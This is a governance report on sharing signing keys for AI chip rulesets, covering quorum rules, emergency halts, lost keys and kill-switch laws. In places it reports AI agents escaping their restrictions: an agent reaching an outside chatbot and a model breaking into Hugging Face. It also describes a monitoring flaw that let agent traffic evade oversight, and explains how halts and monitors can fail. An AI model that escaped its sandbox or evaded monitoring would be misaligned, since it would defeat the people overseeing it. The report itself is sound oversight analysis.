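5. Each signer moves to a separate signing device and checks that the hash on its screen is the agreed one.
6. The file stays unchanged for a waiting period, perhaps five working days, so that people inside and outside the holders can raise objections. Any edit restarts the clock.
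7. Each holder writes down its reasons before seeing anyone else's.
8. The holders that approve sign.
9. The requester enters the hash, the statement, the reasons and the signatures in a public append-only log.

The fourth and fifth steps would have exposed the swap at Bybit, because the device would have shown a different hash from the one the signers had calculated. They would not expose a harmful change that was in the source code from the start, so somebody also has to read the code and test its effects, although urgent repairs need a shorter procedure.

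### Reproducible builds

People read source code, but a chip runs the binary file that a compiler makes from it, and the two may not match. In the Bybit hack, according to Curvegrid, the hackers left Safe's public source code alone and altered the version running on its servers, so an audit of only the public code would have found nothing wrong.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party can use the same source code, build environment and instructions to produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a time stamp or folder name ending up in the file. Engineers have to remove these differences, or the hashes will not match.

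Five holders can then build the firmware separately and compare the hashes. If one differs, they investigate before anyone signs. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the software security group OpenSSF, describes this as a way for several outsiders to agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect.

Matching hashes show that the file came from the source code that everyone read, but not whether that code is wise. If all five holders used the same tampered compiler, they would produce identical bad files and the hashes would still match. At least one holder should therefore build its compiler from source, starting with different tools from the others.

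### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list of entries. People can add to it, but nobody can secretly remove or alter an entry. Suppose the log contains four updates, A, B, C and D. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes A's result together with B's and C's together with D's. The operator then hashes those two results together to get a single value called the root, and signs and publishes it. Changing any entry would change the root.

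To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies D's hash and the combined hash for A and B. A chip can hash C, combine the three values and check whether the result matches the signed root. The proof grows much more slowly than the log, and a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

If chips refuse any update without such a proof, the holders cannot secretly send a special ruleset to one customer or country. The update would be visible to everyone, although someone would still have to check for it. An operator might also show chips a different list from the one it shows the public, so independent watchers need to compare the roots they receive.

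The log's operator can also block an update by declining to log it. Letting chips accept a proof from either of two separately run logs would reduce that risk. If the firmware is confidential, the log can publish its hash without the code, but then only people with access to the code could rebuild the firmware.

### What an informed refusal requires

A competent engineer can compare hashes without knowing much about AI. Judging whether a model is safe takes access to the model, staff who can test it, confidential information, enough time and the right to ask questions. Outside evaluators have had trouble getting most of these.

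Black-box access, the most limited form of model access, lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it, which can uncover dangerous abilities that prompts miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outsiders often had only black-box access, and that developers decided whether to grant even that.

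*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

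According to the same paper, evaluators receive limited information that they often cannot verify. In one case, OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance may be true, but a key holder that relied on it would be signing on the developer's word.

Evaluators began working inside AI companies in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early visits. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The visit uncovered a flaw in which changing a single setting misclassified agent traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have struggled to find the flaw.

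An investigation can still miss a lot, as the second visit shows. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they delegated a substantial amount of analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

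Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

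These evaluators can publish their findings, but a model can go ahead without their signature. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A signing key would provide that influence. But if the evaluators lacked good access, a key could make matters worse, because the public would take each signature as evidence of a check that nobody had done.

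Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one request in ten is dangerous. If the developer submits only requests with favourable test reports, and the oversight holder reads nothing else, the holder will sign them all. One in ten signed requests will still be dangerous, so the holder's vote adds no information. An independent test that caught only half of the dangerous requests, and failed no safe ones, would lower the share of signed requests that are dangerous from 10 per cent to about 5.

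Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers share that reason with them. An oversight holder's terms of appointment should include the same right to information, and should let the holder refuse to sign if a question goes unanswered, just as it can if a file is missing. The holder also has to pay for its own evaluators, from a budget protected from the developer.

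The holder also needs access well before a release request arrives. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### Raising a training limit

Suppose the developer in the five-holder example asks to triple the largest permitted training run, from 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the current limit in 29 days and the proposed one in 87. Because the change would loosen the ruleset, it needs four of the five signatures.

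All five holders read the changes and build the firmware in the first week. They divide the other work as follows:

| Holder | Main checks | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Assembles its test results, including the bad ones, and explains what it wants to train | Before day 1 |
| Chip maker | Tries the update on each type of chip and forces a return to the baseline ruleset | 1–10 |
| Cloud operator | Splits a trial run across several sites to see whether the chips still count it as one run | 1–10 |
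| Public AI institute | Tests the strongest existing model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks | 1–20 |
| Oversight organisation | Repeats a random sample of the developer's tests, interviews staff and examines how the company monitors its models | 1–25 |

On day 3, four hashes match but the institute's does not. The institute finds that it used an older compiler, rebuilds the file and gets the same hash as the others. On day 8, an engineer at the oversight organisation notices that the update also lengthens operating licences from 7 to 30 days, a change the developer's statement doesn't mention. The developer says it was left over from an earlier draft and removes it. Everybody then builds the file again.

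The hardest part is predicting what a model will be able to do before it has been trained. The institute and the oversight organisation can test only models made under the old limit, then estimate what three times as much computing would add. On day 25, the oversight organisation reports that models' abilities have recently risen faster than the developer forecast, and offers to approve doubling the limit instead of tripling it. The institute agrees. The three companies accept because they need approval from at least one of the two.

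The holders rebuild the file on day 26 and leave it unchanged from day 27 to day 31. On day 32, a little over six weeks after the request, they exchange written reasons, sign the update and log it. That delay is tolerable for a training run planned months ahead. A request to lower the limit would not need 25 days of model testing.

### Signs of routine approval

Holders can come to follow a procedure like this out of habit, especially after a long run of harmless requests. The most obvious warning sign is a holder that never refuses. The effective oversight holder in the earlier example, which refused 80 per cent of dangerous requests and 5 per cent of safe ones, would refuse one request in eight overall, so it would approve 30 in a row only about 2 per cent of the time.

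A key holder that has never refused a request may still be reviewing requests properly. In the training-limit example, the oversight organisation made no formal refusals, but it removed an undisclosed change and reduced the new limit. So auditors should count amended and withdrawn requests as well as refusals. If a holder has no refusals, no amendments and no record of asking questions, it probably isn't reviewing much.

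It is also a bad sign when key holders give their reasons in identical words, particularly when those words are the developer's. Holders who examined the evidence separately may reach the same conclusion, but they are unlikely to describe the evidence in the same sentences.

Very short reviews are the easiest to detect, provided the log records when each holder received the file and when it signed. If the firmware takes six hours to build and a holder signs two hours after receiving the file, it cannot have built the firmware itself. Auditors should also look for holders that regularly wait for the others to sign and then sign within minutes.

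Planted faults would give stronger evidence of whether signers check requests. An auditor could occasionally submit a request whose firmware does not match its source code, or whose statement omits a change, and see who signs it. The firmware file would have to carry a device type that no real chip accepts, so that a careless approval could do no harm.

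## Handling deadlock, lost keys, emergencies and changes of holder

Even holders that review every request carefully can lose their keys, quarrel or go out of business. An arrangement with no plan for these events can fail because of an ordinary mistake, as an association of cryptographers found in 2025.

### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the leading academic conferences in cryptography. In autumn 2025 its members voted for three directors and four officers using Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot and adds up the votes without decrypting them. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the final totals, and all three parts were required. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* quotes the association as saying this was to stop any two trustees from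 colluding to read the result or individual votes.

After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their parts. The third, Moti Yung, had lost the private key, which the IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result, so the IACR cancelled the election and held another with the same voters and candidates. The second vote ran from 21 November to 20 December, according to its election page.

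For the rerun, the association adopted a two-of-three threshold and promised clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, took over. The presidency was one of the seven offices up for election. Naming reserve holders in advance avoids a hurried search for a replacement among people with a stake in the outcome.

heise online's *WTF* describes the new threshold as a slight weakening of security, since two trustees can now read the votes without the third. The cryptographers had apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The software may also have influenced the original rule. Speakers on a podcast, Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), said that Helios did not support thresholds such as two of three, so losing any one part was fatal.

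The mistake delayed the IACR by about five weeks. A similar mistake with an AI key could do much more harm, because the holders cannot reset a fleet of sealed chips to accept new keys. If three of five holders lose their keys under a three-of-five rule, the chips will reject every later ruleset. The first loss is easy to ignore because it does no visible harm. After two losses, all three remaining holders must sign. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its key in a year, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

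### Telling a lost key from a refusal

The public Helios page showed that two trustees had uploaded their parts and one had not. It would have looked the same if the third trustee had withheld the key because they disliked the result. An AI chip receives even less information, because it only counts the signatures sent to it.

A holder that has lost its key should get a new one quickly and keep its seat, but one that refuses to sign should not be replaced by someone more willing. Refusing is a use of the power that the others gave it, and replacing it for that would defeat the purpose of sharing control. A holder under pressure might claim to have lost its key to avoid explaining a refusal, and impatient colleagues might declare an awkward holder's key lost.

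Signed refusals would help the holders tell an objection from a lost key. A holder that objects would sign a short statement containing the request's hash and the word "refused", which proves that its key still works. Each holder could also sign a harmless dated message every week, so that the others learn of a loss before they need the key. A holder that does neither for several days has either lost its key or stopped cooperating, and the others can ask it to show the signing device to witnesses. A secret government order might also forbid a holder to sign a refusal, so the others should investigate a silent holder before replacing it.

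Holders also need a way to replace a lost signing key without the other holders' help. The chip could store a public recovery key for each holder, used only to authorise that holder's new signing key. The holder would keep the matching private key in a separate building. A thief could misuse that private key, so the change should take effect only after two weeks, during which the holder can cancel it with the old signing key.

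### What happens when a ruleset expires

Recovering a key does not help when the holders all have working keys but cannot agree. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, the companion study on international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work through this problem for a small group of "approvers". These are major states or groups of states whose public keys the factory puts into each chip during assembly.

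In the basic configuration, all the approvers must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the old one. Each ruleset has a limited lifetime, for example three months, which the chip measures with its own clock. When a ruleset expires, the chip locks down or falls back to the baseline ruleset.

Early rulesets might last only a month, so that bug fixes reach every chip quickly, and later ones could last longer. The approvers could shorten the lifetimes again if AI began to develop much faster.

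One alternative to expiry is to let owners install updates when they like, have their chips report which ruleset they are running, and threaten retaliation against anyone who falls behind. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could delay installing a strict update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rule.

But expiry means that chips shut down if negotiations fail, and an approver can use the approaching deadline to demand concessions. It would be worse if the approver had secretly found a way around the protections on its own chips, because it could then stop everyone else's chips by refusing to sign anything, while its own kept running.

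### Two blocs against a third

Extensions are meant to remove this threat, but somebody has to choose how many signatures an extension needs. With three approvers, every choice has a serious drawback:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can extend secretly | Who can block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one approver |

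If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, X, Y and Z, then X and Y can threaten to sign nothing until Z meets their demands. This need not put their own chips at risk, because they could sign an extension in private and use it only in their own data centres. A leaked copy would also work on Z's chips, unless the extension named the chips it applied to.

A one-signature rule protects Z from this threat because Z can always extend the old ruleset itself. It also lets Z cheat by signing a stricter ruleset with the others and then secretly extending the old one for its own data centres.

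Having more holders makes the choice easier. If there are five holders and an extension needs two signatures, two holders could conspire to grant one secretly, but four would have to withhold their signatures to block one and demand concessions.

Some people might even want a minority to have this power. Aarne and Petrie note that a group could use it to insist on a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or greater safety. A group with worse demands could use it just as effectively.

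### Catching a secret extension

One remedy is remote attestation, in which a chip sends an inspector a signed statement of the ruleset it is running. Rollback protection stops an owner from passing the inspection and then reinstalling an older ruleset. Together they work for every chip the inspector can reach, but an owner could still smuggle some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit.

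Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, the small computer that enforces the rules on flexHEG chips. The processor would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and keep a record of its signatures. If it had signed a new ruleset for March to May, it would reject a request to extend the old ruleset over the same months. They leave the details to further research.

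One of those details is how to handle urgent repairs. A repair in April would overlap with the ruleset already signed for March to May, so the device would need an exception for newer versions. But a dishonest holder could then sign the secret extension first and the new ruleset afterwards. Numbering each device's signatures consecutively would expose this. If a holder's public signatures jumped from 40 to 42, the other holders would know that number 41 existed and could demand to see it. If the same device also signed a test message every week, they would notice the gap within days.

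Backups complicate this, because a spare device with a copy of the signing key would have its own memory and could sign a second ruleset numbered 41. The recovery key avoids this problem because it can introduce a new signing key but cannot sign a ruleset.

A public log would be a simpler way to catch cheats, provided that chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in the log. Somebody would need to bring that proof to any chip cut off from the network.

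### Making a failed vote less costly

A deadlock is less serious if the chips remain useful when it happens. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights because it guarantees that owners can run sufficiently small computations, whatever the approvers decide. If the baseline ruleset allowed most uses other than research, the system might not need extensions.

They expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions. If it is meant to bind future holders, it also has to be right the first time, because making it impossible to remove also makes it impossible to correct. A fixed size limit also becomes looser as developers learn to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a particular ability halved every year, then after five years a run at the baseline limit could achieve what once took 32 times as much computing.

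A ratchet, which only allows rules to be loosened, gives owners similar protection, but it also prevents anyone from adding a restriction or making owners patch a flaw. Aarne and Petrie say a ratchet might still make sense after a major incident, if governments agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but did not know how dangerous. Governments could ban every computation above a moderate size on the new chips, then add exceptions as evidence accumulated.

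At first, the restricted chips might go only to data centres that ran approved models, while older chips did everything else. Research would move to the restricted chips after a pause. Owners who had declined updates would then have some reason to accept them, because research chips could block the transfer of an advanced model to any chip without the latest controls. But fixed limits would become looser here too, and the older chips would stay outside the system.

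Another approach is to limit what future rulesets can do. These limits are most useful when they concern numbers and lists, including the list of authorised signers, because a chip can enforce a rule such as "never set the limit below this number". Nobody has turned "never put one country at a disadvantage" into a precise test that a chip could apply. A rule that slows one type of chip might be a sensible response to a flaw or an attempt to harm the country that uses it, and the code could be the same in both cases.

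### An emergency halt for the five holders

The five holders in the running example need four signatures to renew the licence of a training cluster, so any two can stop it by refusing. With seven-day licences, however, they might have to wait almost a week. An emergency halt would close that gap:

| Type of halt | Authorised by | Applies to | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Four holders, in advance | One job | 6 hours |
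| Emergency | Any two holders | One training cluster | 72 hours |
| Ratified | Any three holders | The same cluster | 30 days |

The durations are only a starting point. An emergency halt should do nothing except stop work. If two holders could also use it to install firmware, release a model or change the list of signers, they could bypass every other threshold.

Once two holders have signed a halt, all five have 72 hours to study the evidence. The halt continues only if three of them ratify it. Otherwise it ends without anyone having to sign, and the cluster resumes if its licence is still valid. This puts the burden on those who want the halt to continue, because if ending it required a vote, they could prolong it just by staying away. Both the original signers and anyone who votes against ratification should publish their reasons.

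Two holders could abuse the process by signing a new halt whenever the last one ended. To prevent this, the chips could be set to accept only one unratified halt per cluster every 30 days, which would limit the lost time to 10 per cent. A second halt within that period would need three signatures from the start.

Requiring only two signatures also makes a fast response more likely. If each of the five holders independently has a 50 per cent chance of signing within half an hour, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least two will sign in that time, compared with 19 per cent for at least four.

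All this assumes that the operator obeys stop commands. An operator that ignores them can keep running until its licence expires, and a 72-hour halt might end before a seven-day licence expires. Training clusters therefore need shorter licences, perhaps of a day, even though network failures would then interrupt research more often.

### Halts that cannot wait for people

Half an hour may be far too long. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research job within 35 seconds. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the process:

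1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and rejects the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores permissions so the software does not have to look them up each time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. The software also rejects every request if Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it.

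People have been much slower. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert, more than 250 times Control Room's limit.

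That was one company dealing with its own system. Two holders in different countries would also have to wake the right people, share evidence, reach their signing devices and compare hashes. Nobody has published timings for an emergency signature by several organisations, but an hour would probably be a good result.

The holders should therefore authorise halts in advance for events that could cause serious harm within about an hour, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network, a model's weights starting to leave the cluster, or somebody switching off the monitoring. Four holders would sign a rule that defines the trigger, the jobs it covers and how long the halt can last. A machine on site would apply the rule, and the holders would review the evidence afterwards. The trigger should be part of the signed ruleset so that the developer can't quietly make it less sensitive.

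People can decide what to do when a danger develops over days, such as after a worrying test result or the disappearance of a shipment of chips. OpenAI's rule is a useful compromise for alarms that leave less time but that staff can still check: the activity is paused unless staff identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If an employee sleeps through the alarm, the company loses computing time rather than letting a dangerous job continue.

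A false alarm could harm patients at the hospital in the earlier example, so neither automatic halts nor Control Room's response to its own failure would suit it. Even for research, the holders should test automatic halts on randomly chosen live jobs. The September incident shows that a stop can fail when it is needed, and a written rule would not have revealed that.

### Replacing a holder

Over the life of a chip, some holders will change so much that they should no longer have a key. Each kind of change needs a different response:

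| What happens | First step | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Another company buys the holder | Suspend the key on the day of the sale | Decide whether the new owner may keep the seat |
| The holder goes bankrupt | Suspend the key and secure the device | Give the seat to a named reserve |
| Somebody compromises the key | Suspend it within minutes | Give the same holder a new key after an investigation |
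| The holder obstructs the others | Leave the key working | Ask an outside panel to judge its conduct |

The sale of an organisation that holds a key is easy to overlook because the same staff may keep using the same device. The appointment contract should require notice before a sale, and the new owner's other interests should count towards the cap on affiliated seats. If the developer bought the chip maker, for example, one company would have two of the five keys.

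If a holder goes bankrupt, an administrator may take charge of its property to raise money for creditors. The other holders would not want the administrator to sell the signing device or a signature. They could own the device jointly and lend it to the holder, though a court might still have to decide who can take it back.

Speed matters most when a key is compromised, so the holder should be able to suspend its own key with one signature. A thief could do the same, but would only disable the key they had stolen. If the holder doesn't know about the theft or won't admit it, three of the other four holders could suspend the key for up to 30 days.

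A suspension should never lower the number of signatures that an action needs. If a three-of-five rule became a simple majority of the remaining holders, an attacker who got two holders suspended would need only two signatures instead of three. Keeping the threshold at three prevents this, though it makes deadlock more likely.

Obstruction is the hardest to judge, because the others may see an oversight holder's refusals as obstruction. The panel should therefore look at conduct, such as missed deadlines or failure to read the evidence, and should have no power to punish an honest refusal. Reviews of earlier decisions would help the panel tell a careful holder from one that rejects everything.

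Replacing a holder's key also takes time to have full effect. A chip keeps accepting the old key until it receives a new table of signers or an order suspending the key, and an owner might keep some chips offline on purpose. If rulesets last three months, a dismissed holder's signature could still count on those chips for up to three months. This is another reason to keep ruleset lifetimes short.

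### A quorum to change the quorum

Every replacement needs a rule about who may change the table of signers. *Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the design study for the chips, describes updates that can require approval from different parties, and depend on other conditions, according to their type. An update can also change the rules for accepting later updates. Without that ability, a fleet would be stuck with its original holders, including any that had closed down.

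It also gives a controlling group a way to make its control permanent. Suppose the five holders require four signatures to loosen a ruleset but only three to change the table. The developer, the chip maker and the cloud operator want to triple the training limit, and the other two object. The three companies first sign a new table that replaces the oversight organisation with a friendly consultancy. Then they loosen the ruleset with four signatures, including the consultancy's. Both steps are valid, so changing the table must require at least as many signatures as any action the table controls.

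If changing the table required four of the five signatures, the companies would need the public institute's help to expel the oversight organisation. If one company had given its key to an auditor, the other two would need both the auditor and the institute. Requiring all five signatures would let every holder veto its own removal, but it would also recreate the IACR's problem, since one lost key could prevent any change to the table. Even under the four-of-five rule, two lost keys would prevent changes. This is another reason to have separate recovery keys, which let holders recover from such losses without a vote on membership.

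Delaying a holder's removal gives them a chance to object. The chips could accept a new table only after it had been in the public log for 90 days, and keep counting the old holder's signatures until then. Journalists, courts and customers would have three months to ask why the companies wanted their overseer removed. A stolen key can't safely stay active for that long, so suspending a key has to be a separate, faster process.

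A protected seat would go further. The chip's permanent code could reserve one place in the table for an oversight holder and reject any change to that place unless an outside nominating body had signed it. The companies could not fill the place themselves, even with the institute's support. The protection has to be in permanent code because otherwise the companies could remove it with an ordinary firmware update. Any bug in that code would also be permanent.

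The chip could still check only that the nominating body had signed, not whether the new oversight holder was independent, so anyone who wanted to capture the seat would try to capture the nominators. Several universities and courts in different countries could share the nominating role, with their own signing threshold. They might use their keys only once in ten years, so they would need regular test signatures even more than the five holders do.

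## Comparing shared signing with a single legal authority

The main alternative to sharing a key is to give one official the legal power to stop an AI system, and to let voters, legislators and courts hold that official to account.

The law determines who may give an order, but whether a machine carries it out depends on the signing key. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests a chip that stops unless it receives a message "from the authorities" every minute. Whoever sent that message would hold a governance key. So even a country that trusts one official to decide has to choose how many organisations must sign.

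### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites two recent events as reasons for the bill: an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

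The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to keep the ability to stop the system running, cut off its users and shut it down. In an emergency, the process would go like this:

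1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Neither of the other two has to agree.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies, preserves the model's weights and records, warns users as far as practicable and confirms that it has acted. Officials then verify this, for instance by an audit or inspection.
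4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary gives no answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

Requiring the other two officials to consent would add little, because the president can dismiss all three at will. The same was true of the heads of the departments that oversaw Clipper's two escrow agents.

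A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the maximum rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days. But a company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could keep the system running and pay about 15 per cent of its revenue in penalties. The government could also sue for an injunction. The Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, as the broadcaster DW notes, whereas a chip with an expired licence stops even if its owner is willing to pay a fine.

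The bill covers four kinds of incident outside structured testing: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control. The government could use the emergency power only after such an incident has occurred. This is narrower than the description given by one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe.

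It might not have covered the two events that prompted the bill. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, so lawyers could argue over whether it counted. The problem with Mythos and Fable was their dangerous hacking abilities, which do not count as a covered incident on their own.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, and Feldgoise and colleagues listed it as a proposal in November. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

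### Other approaches in 2026

Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a House bill from Representative Kean and to Senate bill 5417. They observe that only some of the current proposals would let officials order a shutdown. A company required just to build a switch can still decide never to use it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", since a shutdown costs them business.

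*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. The order called for recommendations but did not itself create a power to shut anything down. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four outside advisers. One idea under consideration was to place independent examiners inside AI companies.

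The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that state officials could shut down systems they "deem dangerous". California would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

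In September, the British government rejected a shutdown power proposed by members of both houses of Parliament. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) describes it as a "last-resort power" for the state. The Cabinet Office replied that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Parliament could still pass the legislation, but the government's opposition makes that unlikely.

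On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement instead. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including the ability to "step in" when AI goes wrong and letting independent experts check developers' work. Burnham hopes to reach the agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The announcement contains no new power to shut down a model.

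The US government has already acted without a dedicated law. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) reports that the export directive against Anthropic ordered a halt to foreign use of Mythos and Fable. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning".

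President Trump signed an order on 2 June asking companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes the testing as voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the administration's approach a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A fair comparison with shared keys therefore has to distinguish an official who acts under a published statute from one who improvises.

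Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would give courts the leading role. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

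Private groups are also going to court. Nagle (2026) reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that four nonprofits sued five leading AI companies in November, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for a freeze on frontier development.

The table sets these approaches beside the five-holder example:

| Approach | Who decides | Who can block | How fast | Who answers for mistakes |
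|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Nobody beforehand, except the president | Hours, once an incident has occurred | The Secretary, before Congress and a court |
| Export directive | Commerce Department | Nobody beforehand, except the president | Little warning | The administration |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Not yet settled | Immediately, in an emergency | The state government |
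| UK position | Nobody has a dedicated power | Does not apply | Does not apply | Ministers, for having no power to use |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The court | As fast as the court can hear the case | The government for its evidence and the court for its ruling |
| Five holders, loosening a rule | Four of the five | Any two | About six weeks | Each holder that signed |
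| Five holders, emergency halt | Any two | Nobody for 72 hours, then any three | About an hour at best | The two that signed |

### Who may shut down AI, and on what grounds?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who triggers an AI shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

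The Kill Switch Act gives one person the authority to order a shutdown. It is less clear about what the order would shut off, since one model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. The bill directs the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of letting services move to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

The grounds for acting are too narrow because they exclude a model that is merely capable of causing a catastrophe. They are also too broad, because "loss of control" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, such as disobeying an instruction in a high-stakes setting. Large AI systems misbehave often enough that a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident to cite. Anthropic's test is much harder to meet, but it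 would let a court block a model before it had done any harm.

A threshold rule specifies who decides but not the reasons they may act on. Four signatures are equally valid whether the holders acted on evidence of danger or on a grudge. The agreement that creates a shared key therefore needs its own list of permitted reasons, and someone outside the group needs the power to rule that a reason was not on the list. Without these limits, the holders would have wider discretion than the Secretary.

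### The case for one official

An official at a single legal authority can act after one conversation. Four organisations would rarely sign within half an hour, and even an emergency rule needing two signatures depends on people in different organisations agreeing at short notice.

An official may also know more than the key holders. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone must establish before ordering a shutdown: the source of the incident, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The Act would give the Secretary subpoena and inspection powers to help establish these facts. Key holders would have only the rights in their contracts, and their signatures would affect only their own fleet of chips. If an escaped agent is running on rented servers at a company outside the scheme, the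 Secretary is better placed to find out whom to contact.

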